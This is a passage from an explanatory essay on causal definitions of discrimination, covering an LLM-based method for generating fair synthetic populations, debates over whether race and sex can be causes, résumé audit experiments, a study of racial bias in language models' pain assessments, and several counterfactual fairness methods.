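Exempt variables work like allowed variables, so a path from sex to salary may remain if it passes through an exempt variable. Okanović and colleagues require the exempt set to be "backward closed", meaning that if a variable is exempt, every direct cause of it that the sensitive attribute affects must be exempt too. This guarantees that the remaining effects can be determined from the data. The analyst may exempt education alone, because in this graph sex affects none of education's other causes. Exempting employment alone would break the rule, because education affects employment and would become a recanting witness. The system can still proceed in such cases, but only by relying on fairadapt's assumption about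 ranks.

A user can also reverse the question, giving an applicant's age, education, job and salary and asking for their sex. The system removes the chosen effects from the population model, then draws the answer from it. If the user has removed every effect of sex on the other facts, a salary of $52,000 does not make either sex more likely among people of the same age.

Okanović and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-4B, Llama 3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4-31B. They used US surveys on drug use, health and employment, and an artificial population with known equations. With nothing removed, the group gaps in the stories' final outcomes differed from the real ones by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When the models received only the request, the difference was 4 to 10 points. The table shows the average size of the effects on final outcomes, in percentage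 points, with no exempt variables.

| What the user removes | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Direct effect | 6.82 | 1.32 |
| Indirect effect | Indirect effect | 2.62 | 0.97 |
| Spurious effect | Spurious effect | 2.98 | 0.08 |
| All three | Total gap | 6.56 | 0.54 |

When the user removed all three, the remaining direct, indirect and spurious effects averaged 0.40, 0.20 and 0.07 points. The gap was therefore small because each effect was small, not because larger effects cancelled out, as they do when a predictor only has to equalise the averages.

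The evidence on exemptions is mixed. In the artificial population, Okanović and colleagues exempted education and removed everything else, and the gap in low salaries fell from 9.27 points to 4.15. That is plausible if only the routes through education remained. But when they removed just the non-exempt indirect effects, the indirect effect rose slightly, from 6.96 points to 7.26. It should have fallen, because sex also affects salary through employment alone in that population. Their measurements do not separate exempt routes from others, so we cannot tell from them why it didn't.

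The similar results across all four language models are unsurprising, because the system chooses the facts and the model only has to repeat them. A separate model that read the stories recovered the chosen value at least 98.7 per cent of the time. The method therefore needs good survey data, which it uses to replace a language model's picture of the population rather than correct it.

It also needs the right graph. In a test with twelve graphs, each presented five times, GPT-6 Astra reproduced the researchers' version in 85 per cent of attempts, and the best of the four open models did so in 60 per cent. Some mismatches were reasonable alternatives. For a system that moderates online posts, Astra often treated a message's content as a confounder, whereas the researchers treated it as something the writer's language affects. As with zip code, this choice determines whether a gap counts as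 indirect or spurious, so the user has to check it.

The method controls only the facts on its list. In one of the published stories, written after the user had removed every effect of sex on salary, a woman called Martha enjoys gardening and works part-time as a library assistant, "a role that brings her great joy". The system set her sex, age, education, working hours and pay, and the language model added the gardening, the library job and her joy in it. The evaluation did not measure such details, so the stories could still stereotype women even if the salaries did not.

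## Whether a sensitive attribute can be intervened on

A method that removes the effect of sex on salary presupposes that sex has an effect, and the formulas for such effects all rely on an intervention, do(sex = s) or do(race = r). Nobody can carry out this intervention on a person, though anyone can change the entry in a file. Some statisticians conclude that, strictly speaking, race and sex are not causes. Others think that an effect can exist, and that researchers can estimate its size from data, even if nobody could carry out the intervention.

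### Holland's case against race as a cause

In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) argued that something can be a cause only if it could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. The experiment may be unethical or impractical, but it must make sense for the same person to either receive the treatment or not. A student could have had different schooling, so schooling can affect a test result. Race and sex are attributes, and Holland thought that a person whose attributes changed would no longer be the same person, so there would be nobody whose two results we could compare.

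Holland's example is a woman who does well in an exam. Saying that she did well because her teacher coached her compares her result with the one she would have had without coaching. On Holland's view, saying that she did well because she is a woman can only mean that women do better than men on average. Saying that she did well because she studied is harder to classify, since an experimenter might stop her from studying but could hardly make her study voluntarily.

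According to Greiner's *Causation and Manipulation*, the statisticians Holland and Donald Rubin summed up the position in the motto "no causation without manipulation", though Greiner doubts that researchers keep to it. Race can still have a role in research under this motto. Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, proposed using it to study how the effects of real treatments vary. If coaching adds ten points to White students' scores and four to Black students' scores, coaching is the cause of both gains, and race is used to compare them. But this approach gives no meaning to a rejected applicant's complaint that she lost a job because of her race.

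The rule that attributes cannot be causes also excludes ordinary causal claims, which makes it a doubtful guide to what can be a cause. Holland, for example, rejected the claim that pupils' achievement affects their choice of secondary school, because achievement is an attribute too.

Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, gives a better reason for caution, which is that there are often too many possible interventions on race, not too few. An experimenter could change a person's appearance, other people's beliefs about them, or (in one philosopher's thought experiment) their genes before birth. These changes would have different effects. Suppose someone asks whether she failed to get a job last week because of her race. Imagining that she had lived her whole life as a member of another race doesn't answer her question, since she might then never have applied.

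For Weinberger, what matters is whether a person's race could vary while other facts about her stayed the same, not whether she would still be the same person. If everything else had to change too, we could not distinguish an effect of race from a fact that race merely helps to predict.

### Pearl's reply

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, describes do(X = x) as the smallest change that gives X the value x, however that change is made. On this account, sex counts as a cause because hormone levels and height respond to it. Pearl compares such variables to the pressure in a tyre. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of gas, yet it makes sense to ask how pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride.

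An effect that nobody can produce directly may still be useful. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, considers a diet I that affects life expectancy Y only through cholesterol X:

E(Y | do(I)) = Σ_x P(x | do(I)) · E(Y | do(x))

Suppose people would live to 80 on average with low cholesterol and to 76 with high cholesterol. A diet that raised the share of people with low cholesterol from 20 to 50 per cent would add 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 years, to average lifespan. The most any diet could add through cholesterol is 3.2 years, the gain if everyone's cholesterol became low. An experiment on the diet can also test the model indirectly by checking whether the predicted gain appears.

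The argument works less well for race. A diet changes people's cholesterol, whereas policies against discrimination act on what follows from race, for example by hiding applicants' names or improving certain schools, and leave race itself unchanged. The effect of race therefore does not limit what these policies can achieve in the same way. Pearl also uses these quantities as steps in a calculation, much as engineers use complex numbers, and do(race = r) can serve as a step in predicting what would happen if employers could not see names.

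Pearl is right that the effect has a definite value once someone supplies the model. But the model has to specify what would change if race changed and what would stay the same, and this is often what people disagree about.

### What researchers change instead

Researchers can avoid the dispute by asking about something that an experiment could change.

| What changes | Discrimination it captures | Discrimination it leaves out |
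|---|---|---|
| A decision-maker's perception of race | Worse treatment by that person or firm after a chosen moment | Earlier discrimination, and neutral rules that harm a group |
| A signal of race, such as a name | Worse treatment in response to that signal | Responses to other signals, and harm through qualifications |
| One component of race, such as skin colour | Bias against that component | Bias that depends on several components together |
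| Living conditions, such as schooling | Disadvantage that comes from unequal conditions | Individual cases of unequal treatment |

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) shift attention from people's traits to how others perceive them, using studies of race in death penalty decisions as examples. Greiner explains in *Timing Is Everything* that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. The perception does not change facts settled before that moment, but it may affect later ones.

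Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, turn this into a definition of fairness. Let Y(1) and Y(0) be the decisions that a person would receive if the decision-maker perceived them as belonging to one group or the other. The process is fair on average if

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = 0

Whether an analyst finds discrimination depends on where in the hiring process the analysis starts. Suppose 100 men and 100 equally qualified women interview for a job. The interviewer passes 50 of the men and 30 of the women, and a panel then hires everyone who passed. An analyst who compares only the candidates who reached the panel will find no discrimination, while one who starts with the interview will find a gap of 20 percentage points.

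A later starting point lets the analyst compare people who are more alike, because more facts count as background, but it leaves out any earlier discrimination. This suits a lawsuit against one employer, who is not usually liable for what schools did, but not an inquiry into why so few members of a group are qualified.

Weinberger points out that an analyst cannot simply replace race with perceived race in a causal graph. An employer's perception of an applicant's race may explain the hiring decision but not the applicant's schooling, which came before it. Perceptions are also hard to specify when several people make the decision at different times.

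Weinberger's proposal starts from what experimenters change, which is usually a signal, meaning a piece of evidence about race. The experimenter gives the signal the value it would have had if the person's race had been different. For example, putting a White-sounding name on a Black applicant's résumé changes the signal but not the applicant's race. If C is the category, S the signal and Y the outcome, the result is the nested counterfactual Y(c, S(c′)), in which only the signal responds to the change from c to c′.

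The same method can show whether authenticity affects the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but an auctioneer could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. This changes only the catalogue entry, not the painting's authenticity, although buyers respond to authenticity only through such evidence.

The signal account also covers experiments in which nobody alters a name or a face. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the racial makeup of drivers police stopped by day and by night. If darkness hides a driver's race, a larger racial disparity by day suggests that officers use race when they can see it.

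The method becomes less clear as the number of signals grows. Weinberger describes a play that restaged a 2016 presidential debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, with a man in Clinton's role and a woman in Trump's. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the original, partly because he smiled so much. But people may read a smile differently on a man, so a fair comparison might also have to change the smile, then the gestures and the choice of words, with no obvious place to stop.

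Weinberger also claims that if an employer rejects a White applicant in the mistaken belief that he is Black, the applicant does not suffer racial discrimination, because signals matter only when they track the real category. This seems wrong. In the earlier example, the employer who takes a Sikh for a Muslim clearly discriminates on the basis of religion, and British law covers discrimination based on mistaken perceptions. The perception account handles such cases better.

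Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements, some of which researchers can change or observe changing. *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025) lists three problems that this approach responds to: nobody can manipulate race, almost everything else about a person comes after it, and racial categories are unstable. Studying skin colour and dialect separately can show which element an employer reacts to.

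Weinberger objects that the account gives no rule for what belongs in the bundle, and that a name on a résumé is evidence of race, not part of it. Measuring the effect of each element separately can also mislead. Suppose an employer rejects anyone whose name or accent suggests that they are Black. If a Black applicant has both such a name and such an accent, changing only one makes no difference, so a researcher who varied one element at a time would find no discrimination.

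The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed in 2014 that researchers could interpret a "race effect" as the gap that would remain between racial groups if other conditions, such as childhood income, were the same for both. The imagined intervention would then change income, which governments can do.

For example, the earlier Berkeley calculation implies that if women had applied to the six largest departments in the same proportions as men, the admission gap would have changed from 14 points in men's favour to 7 points in women's favour. This assumes that the departments would have treated the additional women like those who did apply. The calculation can help someone decide whether to change where women apply, but it does not explain why their choices differed from men's. A remaining gap also does not prove discrimination, since it could come from unrecorded conditions.

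### Names on résumés

Audit experiments, in which researchers send employers matched applications, are a good test of these accounts. According to the National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), researchers cannot assign race at random, so they have to translate experimental results into claims about discrimination.

In the best-known example, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan randomly assigned names to résumés and sent them to employers. Résumés with White-sounding names drew about 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap. The experiment therefore establishes an average effect of names, but it does not show what employers inferred from them.

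On the perception account, the names changed the race that employers perceived, while on Weinberger's account they supplied the signal that a different race would have produced. Both accounts require that employers could not infer an applicant's race from anything else on the page, and Weinberger notes that the experiment would have failed if a college or neighbourhood had still revealed it. Both also require that employers did not infer anything else that mattered to them from the names.

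The main worry is that names can suggest social class as well as race. Suppose employers call back 9 per cent of résumés with White-sounding names and 6 per cent of those with Black-sounding names, and that the Black-sounding names also suggest a poorer family. Race might account for two points of the gap and class for one, or the reverse. A researcher could better separate the two effects by adding White-sounding names that suggest a poor family and Black-sounding names that suggest a rich one.

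Even then, subtracting the part due to class would not always be right. If an employer assumes that an applicant is poor because it thinks he is Black, that assumption is one way race harms him. But if his name would suggest poverty whatever his race, the employer may be penalising class instead. Weinberger concedes that the signal account cannot separate race from class, and largely leaves the matter to sociologists and historians.

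The experiment also doesn't measure how employers treat people in interviews. Because it gives both groups equivalent qualifications, it leaves out any discrimination that affected their schooling or earlier careers.

### The "but-for" test

American courts ask a similar counterfactual question. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Supreme Court required a plaintiff to show that it "would not have suffered the loss of a legally protected right" but for race. Later that year, in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the court explained that courts applying a but-for test "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

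The instruction is only as clear as the list of what stays the same. *Bostock* concerned whether the ban on sex discrimination protects gay and transgender employees. In a hypothetical case, an employer fires a man for being married to a man.

| What stays the same when his sex changes | The comparison | Would the employer fire her? |
|---|---|---|
| The sex of his spouse | A woman married to a man | No |
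| His being in a same-sex marriage | A woman married to a woman | Yes |

Sex is a but-for cause of the dismissal under the comparison in the first row, which the court adopted, but is irrelevant under the comparison in the second. Weinberger, discussing a case of this kind, argues that the choice between comparisons depends on what sex means in a society and why the law protects it, and that facts about the employee cannot settle this choice.

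In a résumé audit, the researcher keeps everything on the page the same except the name. The researcher can then answer the but-for question about employers in general, but rarely about one applicant. With callback rates of 9 per cent for White-sounding names and 6 per cent for Black-sounding names, the bounds used for the entrance test imply that between 3 and 9 per cent of the résumés would have received a callback only with a White-sounding name. Since employers turned down 94 per cent of the résumés with Black-sounding names, the chance that the name made the difference for any one of these is at most about 10 per cent. The audit could therefore be overwhelming evidence of discrimination in a labour market and still fall far short of what a single plaintiff has to prove, unless she has other evidence about her own case.

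### Stating race and suggesting it by name

An experimenter can also test whether two signals of the same attribute have the same effect. Young and Matthews did this with language models in November 2026 (*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*). In the United States, patients from racial minorities receive less treatment for pain than White patients, and models trained on medical text might reproduce this pattern.

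Young and Matthews gave the models medical cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex. They used all eight combinations of four races (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and two sexes. Some prompts included the race and sex, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman", while others included only a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to recommend an opioid. Young and Matthews compared each answer with the answer for a White man with the same symptoms.

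The researchers began with four open-weight models and six cases of their own, including kidney stones and a broken leg. In a pilot, each case included the patient's own pain rating, but the models mostly repeated that number, so the researchers replaced it with a description of the patient's behaviour. They then widened the study to 17 models in 24 configurations, with different settings for reasoning and numerical precision. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Seventeen of the configurations also answered 50 cases written by a clinician, from the Q-Pain collection.

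None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Six were significant after a weaker correction within each configuration, and all six showed a higher pain rating or more opioids for Black patients. The table compares the two cues on the Q-Pain cases.

| | Race stated | Race suggested by name |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations that rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients' | 15 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
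| Median difference, in points out of 10 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Largest difference, in points out of 10 | +0.15 | +0.08 |
| Significant comparisons within a configuration | 6 | 0 |

These differences are far too small to matter to a patient. Asking a model the same question again changed its answer almost as often as changing the patient's identity did. The choice of model mattered much more. Across models, the share of answers recommending a high opioid dose for the White man ranged from 6 to 93 per cent.

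The results for opioids are less certain than those for pain ratings. The first part of the study had only six cases, so it could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. On the Q-Pain cases, most differences in how often a model offered an opioid were shown to be within 10 points, but over half of the configurations offered one to nearly every White man, so no other group could have been offered opioids much more often. The proprietary models were small ones from 2025, so the findings may not apply to current flagship models.

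Young and Matthews suggest that training may have made models more careful when a prompt explicitly mentions a protected attribute, though they did not test this. If they are right, an auditor who states a patient's race measures the model's reaction to the word, and the model may not react that way when the medical notes contain only a name. Their evidence that the two cues have different effects is weak, because they did not test the difference, and the DeepSeek model with reasoning off rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher when the prompt stated race and 0.14 points higher when it used a name. A study they cite by Manuel Tonneau and colleagues provides stronger support. It used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways.

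Even two names for the same group can give different results. In the six-case study, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Almost all of this difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two names used for White men. The other patients' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than his, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. Young and Matthews did not test this difference formally either, but a researcher who had used only Greg Baker might have mistaken the effect of one name for a racial effect and reported it.

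The name condition also failed to hide each patient's sex, because the Q-Pain cases kept their pronouns. A hospital auditing its own system would have to vary whatever its notes contain, which could include dialect, address and insurance status, none of which Young and Matthews tested.

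## The objection that race and gender cannot be isolated

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu argue that race and sex partly consist of the facts that causal models show as their effects, such as people's schooling and careers, so nobody can change a person's race or sex and leave those facts as they were. They therefore doubt that everything else on a résumé stays the same when a researcher changes the name, as the researcher assumes. Holland objected that no experimenter could assign race, but their objection would hold even if someone could.

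### The argument from modularity

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, reject the argument but set it out clearly. In slightly simpler words, it runs:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if their race causes others to treat them worse.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular, meaning that we can change race, or anything it affects, without changing the model's other equations.
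3. Society constructs race out of features such as names, schooling, neighbourhood and treatment by others, so race is not modular.
4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

The third premise depends on the difference between causing something and constituting it. A cause is separate from its effect and comes before it, as when someone throws a rock and then a window breaks. What constitutes a thing makes it what it is, with no delay. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, point out that August does not cause summer in the northern hemisphere, although it is summer there because it is August.

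A crimson ball, for example, is red, but being crimson does not cause it to be red. If an analyst nevertheless draws an arrow from colour to shade in a causal model, modularity requires that someone could set the shade to cyan and leave the colour red, which is impossible.

Suppose a researcher tries to change the applicant on a résumé from Black to White while keeping a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington. Employers would probably read the degree differently on a White applicant's résumé. If attending Howard is part of what it means to be Black in America, drawing an arrow from race to university is the same mistake as drawing one from colour to shade.

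Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. A model with an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" implies that we could send every Catholic to a synagogue on Saturdays instead without changing any other effect of being Catholic. They find this absurd, because Mass is part of what Catholicism is. They make a similar point about Berkeley, arguing that the social meaning of sex includes the fact that more men than women apply to mathematics departments. If equal numbers applied, sex would mean something else, so its effect on admissions in that world would not show whether the university discriminates in ours.

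Kohler-Hausmann (2019) concludes in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an action and judges it. On this view, we cannot identify discrimination by measuring the effect of race, and instead need an account of the practices that make up the category of race and a moral theory of what is fair given those practices.

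### How far the third premise holds

The comparison with colour is too strong when applied to individuals. No ball is both red and cyan, but some White students attend Howard. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we could easily tell a decision-maker that a candidate is a Catholic who skips Mass, and observe the decision. Their objection is about the categories themselves, so it counts most against imagined changes to whole populations. It counts less against an experiment with a few thousand résumés, which doesn't change the social meaning of names and degrees.

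An equation can also let the effect of a Howard degree depend on the applicant's race, so modularity can hold even if employers interpret the degree differently for applicants of different races. Mossé and colleagues object that such an equation already assumes that race and schooling are separate variables, which is the point in dispute. The objection is fair, though the existence of White Howard graduates gives the assumption some support.

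The premise also depends on a demanding theory of race. "Thin" constructionists think that society made race important but that only ancestry and appearance determine which race a person belongs to. On their view, a degree can be an effect of race, so the model can keep the arrow from race to the degree. "Thick" constructionists think that social facts also help determine a person's race. The philosopher Charles Mills, for example, lists seven criteria: bodily appearance, ancestry, the person's awareness of that ancestry, the public's awareness of it, culture, experience and self-identification. Critics worry that on such a theory people could change their race by moving house. Mossé and colleagues reply that a feature can contribute to a person's race even if changing that feature alone would not change their race.

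Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give another argument that sex must be more than a bodily trait. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't wrong in the distinctive way that sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no social significance. If sex were only a bodily trait, rejecting women would also be merely irrational and unkind. They are right that social practices explain why sex discrimination is distinctively wrong, but it does not follow that an applicant's sex cannot cause a rejection. A banknote is money only because of social practices, yet whether a shopkeeper hands over the goods still depends on whether the customer hands over a banknote.

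### One loan applicant and two theories of race

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, discuss a woman called Nora whose mortgage application fails. They argue that "if Nora had not been Latina, she would have got the loan" is neither true nor false until someone specifies what race is and which facts about Nora stay the same.

To add details to their example, suppose Nora earns $40,000. The lender never asks about race. It requires an income of $35,000 in most of the city but $45,000 in Nora's district, where most residents are Latino.

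| What race consists of | What changes | What stays the same | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry and appearance | Nora's ancestry and appearance | Her income and address | Refusal |
| Ancestry, appearance and social position, including neighbourhood | Her ancestry, appearance and address | Her income | Approval |

Changing only Nora's race gets her the loan on the thick theory but makes no difference on the thin theory. A thin theorist could still draw an arrow from race to address and find that race affects the decision indirectly. The two theories would then agree that the loan depends on race but classify the effect differently. On the thin theory, the lender could defend the address rule as a business necessity, whereas on the thick theory it has responded to part of Nora's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept this consequence and say that the usual grounds for separating direct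 from indirect effects fail.

Kasirzadeh and Smart go further and argue that no respectable theory of race supports the counterfactual. Racial sceptics deny that races exist, so on their view there is no race to change. Constructivists keep the concept in order to fight injustice, which Kasirzadeh and Smart think arguably rules out varying it for other purposes. That leaves the theory that races are biological kinds, which they regard as scientifically outdated. Their argument about constructivism is weak, because people can have a political reason for keeping a concept and still use it to ask what would have happened to Nora. Asking that may even help them fight injustice.

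They also describe counterfactual fairness as requiring everything else about a person to stay the same when race or gender changes, although the definition lets schooling or income change as a result.

Their practical advice is sound despite these mistakes. They list questions that a designer should answer before using a counterfactual, including which theory of race the designer has adopted and why, whom the designer consulted, and what justifies keeping almost everything about a person fixed. The answers belong in an audit report because, as Nora's case shows, a reader cannot otherwise tell which of the two verdicts the auditor has reached.

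### Race as a summary of other features

Mossé and colleagues accept a thick theory of race for the sake of argument, but reject both sides' usual assumption that all the variables must appear in one model. They use a low-level model containing a person's detailed features, such as name, ancestry and education, and a high-level model containing race. No arrow joins race to education, because race summarises education and the other features.

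They explain the method with a bird trained to peck at anything red. One model of the bird uses shades, and the other uses only the colours red and blue. An *alignment*, written τ, is a function that turns low-level values into high-level ones. Here, τ turns crimson and scarlet into red, and cyan and turquoise into blue. The alignment is *causally consistent* if an intervention has the same result at both levels. For the bird, this means that

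P(peck | do(shade = s)) = P(peck | do(colour = τ(s)))

for every shade s. Painting a crimson ball cyan stops the bird from pecking, and so does changing red to blue in the simpler model. If the bird pecked only at crimson, consistency would fail. Turning a blue ball red would have no single effect, because the result would depend on the shade of red.

In the same way, changing someone's race means changing their detailed features so that τ maps them to a different race. Each model, taken separately, is modular. We still cannot change race without changing some of its constituents, but that is no more of a problem than being unable to change a ball's colour without changing its shade.

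This also gives a meaning to résumé audits. If the alignments are consistent, then

P(callback | do(race₁)) − P(callback | do(race₂)) = P(callback | do(résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(résumé₂))

where each résumé stands for everyone who could have submitted it, and each race is the most common one among those people.

Consistency is a strong assumption. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" alters the race a résumé suggests, and so may changing "Harvard" to "Howard". Suppose the first change lowers the callback rate by three percentage points and the second by one. Race then has no single effect on callbacks, and somebody has to decide how to combine the two numbers. Mossé and colleagues allow approximate consistency, which requires almost all the separate effects to be close to their average. They expect a correct theory of race to produce a largely consistent alignment, but later call it an open question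 whether any plausible alignment is consistent across different settings. The later statement is safer, because a theory can correctly describe what race consists of even if employers react very differently to its parts.

A consistent alignment would not show that an audit had compared the right people. Greg's résumé may match thousands of typical White applicants, while the same résumé with Jamal's name matches a few unusual Black applicants, or none. An auditor can still defend the comparison with the moral argument that Black and White graduates of mostly White schools deserve equal treatment.

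Using two models makes some experiments easier to describe. Suppose a man and a woman, both wearing skirts, attend identical job interviews. In a single model, keeping clothing the same means treating it as separate from gender, which is odd if the auditor wants to know how employers treat men who break gendered rules about dress. With two models, the auditor can treat clothing as part of gender and still keep it the same for both candidates.

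Mossé and colleagues also separate two questions that critics often conflate. Suppose a girl called Oona is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. We can ask whether she could watch it if she were an adult, which changes her features, or if society had different norms about childhood, which changes the alignment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want to replace causal diagrams with diagrams of what constitutes a category, and to ask how the category's meaning would change if its constituents did. Mossé and colleagues reply that this is still a causal question of the second kind. They are right about the logic, but an analyst would rarely have data on how people behave under norms that no society has adopted.

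The two-model approach lets researchers keep the total effect of race, but not every effect they want to measure. If education is part of race, it cannot also be a mediator between race and hiring. An analyst who accepts the thick theory therefore cannot separate a direct effect of race from an indirect effect through education.

### Reasoning backwards

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, ask what would have to be different for a person of the same race to get a different decision, so they never have to change race. Their method uses a *backtracking counterfactual*, which keeps every equation and changes the values of the background variables. We reason this way when we say that if a student who failed had passed, she must have studied harder. Because the method replaces no equations, it does not need modularity.

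It has three steps:

1. Decide which background conditions the person could have had differently, and how likely each alternative is. Bynum and colleagues write this as P_B(U* | U), where the asterisk marks an alternative.
2. Keep the sensitive attribute as it is, and select the alternatives that lead to the decision in question.
3. Compare the groups' qualifications in those alternatives. The analyst chooses which facts count as qualifications, and these form the "opportunity set", S.

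The decisions give groups equal opportunity if

P(S* | Ŷ* = y, A = a) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y, A = a′)

for every decision y and every pair of groups. In one example, a firm hires everyone in the majority group, but hires members of a minority only if their qualification score is above zero. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Among the alternatives that lead to a job, the average score is 0 for the majority and about 0.8 for the minority. The firm fails the test, and nobody has had to imagine a minority applicant as a member of the majority.

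Whether a predictor passes depends heavily on the opportunity set. Bynum and colleagues simulated a firm whose applicants differed in a qualification because of circumstances linked to their age. When the opportunity set included that qualification, every predictor failed. When they removed it, a predictor could easily pass by ignoring both the qualification and the circumstances.

They also tested four predictors on 5,000 of the law students described earlier. When the opportunity set contained the students' entrance exam scores, all four failed the criterion, including one that guessed at random. A school that admitted students by lottery would also fail if its applicants' exam scores differed by race, even though it treated them identically. Bynum and colleagues conclude that fairness in such cases requires changing the process that produced the unequal scores. Their criterion is therefore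 seriously limited as a test of whether a particular school discriminates, and is better suited to detecting unequal opportunity in a society.

A thick constructionist could still object that the method treats race and schooling as separate things. The law school model still calculates each exam score as a part that depends on race and sex plus a remainder, although Bynum and colleagues no longer have to claim that this equation would still hold under an intervention on race.

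### Comparing a complainant with her counterfactual's peers

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, keep the intervention but change the comparison. In ordinary situation testing, an auditor takes a woman who complains about a lender, finds the women and men most similar to her, and checks whether the lender refuses the women more often. Alvarez and Ruggieri think this is unfair if being a woman has lowered her income, because a man with the same income has overcome less. Their method has four steps:

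1. Use a causal model to calculate the income and savings the woman would have had as a man.
2. Find the k women most similar to her as she is.
3. Find the k men most similar to her counterfactual self.
4. Subtract the men's refusal rate, p_t, from the women's, p_c. A positive difference suggests discrimination.

They count a difference as statistically significant at the 5 per cent level if

p_c − p_t − 1.645 × √{[p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)] / k} > 0

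The first test of the method used invented loan applicants, generated from equations written for the test. The equations lower women's incomes and bank balances. The lender approves anyone whose income plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. The table shows averages, with k = 15, for the women whom only the new method flagged.

| Group | Income | Balance | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women similar to the complainant | $86,332 | $24,734 | 92% |
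| Men similar to the complainant | $85,911 | $24,790 | 99% |
| Men similar to her counterfactual self | $96,898 | $28,677 | 5% |

The ordinary test detects nothing wrong, because the lender refuses men with the same finances just as often. The new method shows a difference of 87 points, and the formula gives a lower limit of 72 for that difference.

Alvarez and Ruggieri also used the law school data, but with their own admission rule, which accepts only 505 of 21,790 applicants. The table shows how many people each method flags when k is 15, with statistically significant cases in brackets.

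| Data | People tested | Ordinary method | Counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, women | 1,712 | 55 (44) | 288 (272) |
| Law school, non-White applicants | about 3,500 | 33 (28) | 256 (244) |
| Law school, women | about 9,500 | 77 (57) | 78 (43) |
| Law school, non-White women | about 1,800 | 14 (14) | 130 (130) |

The last row treats non-White women as a group of their own. When Alvarez and Ruggieri instead required separate evidence of discrimination by race and by sex, as they say EU law does, the counterfactual method flagged only eight. This result supports the concern of some legal scholars that separate tests miss discrimination against people who belong to both groups.

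The counterfactual method flags more people whenever the causal model contains a larger penalty, so a higher count does not show that the method is more accurate. In the law school model, the penalty is much larger for race than for sex, so the counts rise sharply for race and hardly at all for women. The formula also gives too small a margin of error in extreme cases. If the lender refuses all 15 women and approves all 15 men, the margin is zero.

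Alvarez and Ruggieri claim that the method can find discrimination even when a decision is counterfactually fair. In the loan data, a version that includes the complainant and her counterfactual in their comparison groups flagged 420 women, 44 more than a check of counterfactual fairness did. But their published averages imply that the lender approved all 44. None of the 44 comparison groups contained a refusal, so each woman's counterfactual got the loan. If the lender had refused the woman herself, the check of counterfactual fairness would have flagged her too. In each of these cases, the method found that the lender refused some similar women, which may be useful to an auditor but doesn't give the woman who got her loan grounds for a complaint.

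The method answers the objection to changing race or sex while everything else stays the same. It does not answer the modularity objection, because it still relies on an intervention and an arrow from the attribute to income. Alvarez and Ruggieri suggest that the parties to a dispute should agree on a causal model, and they consider whether the model is true secondary. Agreement may be enough to settle a negotiation, but a lender that rejects the model has no reason to accept conclusions drawn from it.

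### What the objection defeats

The objection is strongest against models that treat parts of race as mediators. If schooling helps to constitute race, a "direct effect of race" with schooling held fixed measures only what is left of race without schooling. An essay in the online magazine Phenomenal World (2019) similarly criticizes path-specific methods. These methods count more effects as discriminatory, but they still switch race between White and Black at the top of a diagram and trace the results downwards. An analyst can keep these methods by adopting a thin theory of race, which excludes factors such as schooling, but then has to defend that theory.

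Imagined changes to whole populations, such as women applying to Berkeley's departments in the same proportions as men, are doubtful on either theory. If hundreds more women had applied to department A, its committee might have come to see women in the field differently. The earlier calculation based on this change divides up a past gap but does not predict what would happen if women's applications actually changed.

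Name-based audits and counterfactual fairness withstand the objection if their users state what they take race to be and which features change with it. Tests that flip an input withstand it without such a statement, but the auditor still needs a theory of race to explain why the result matters.

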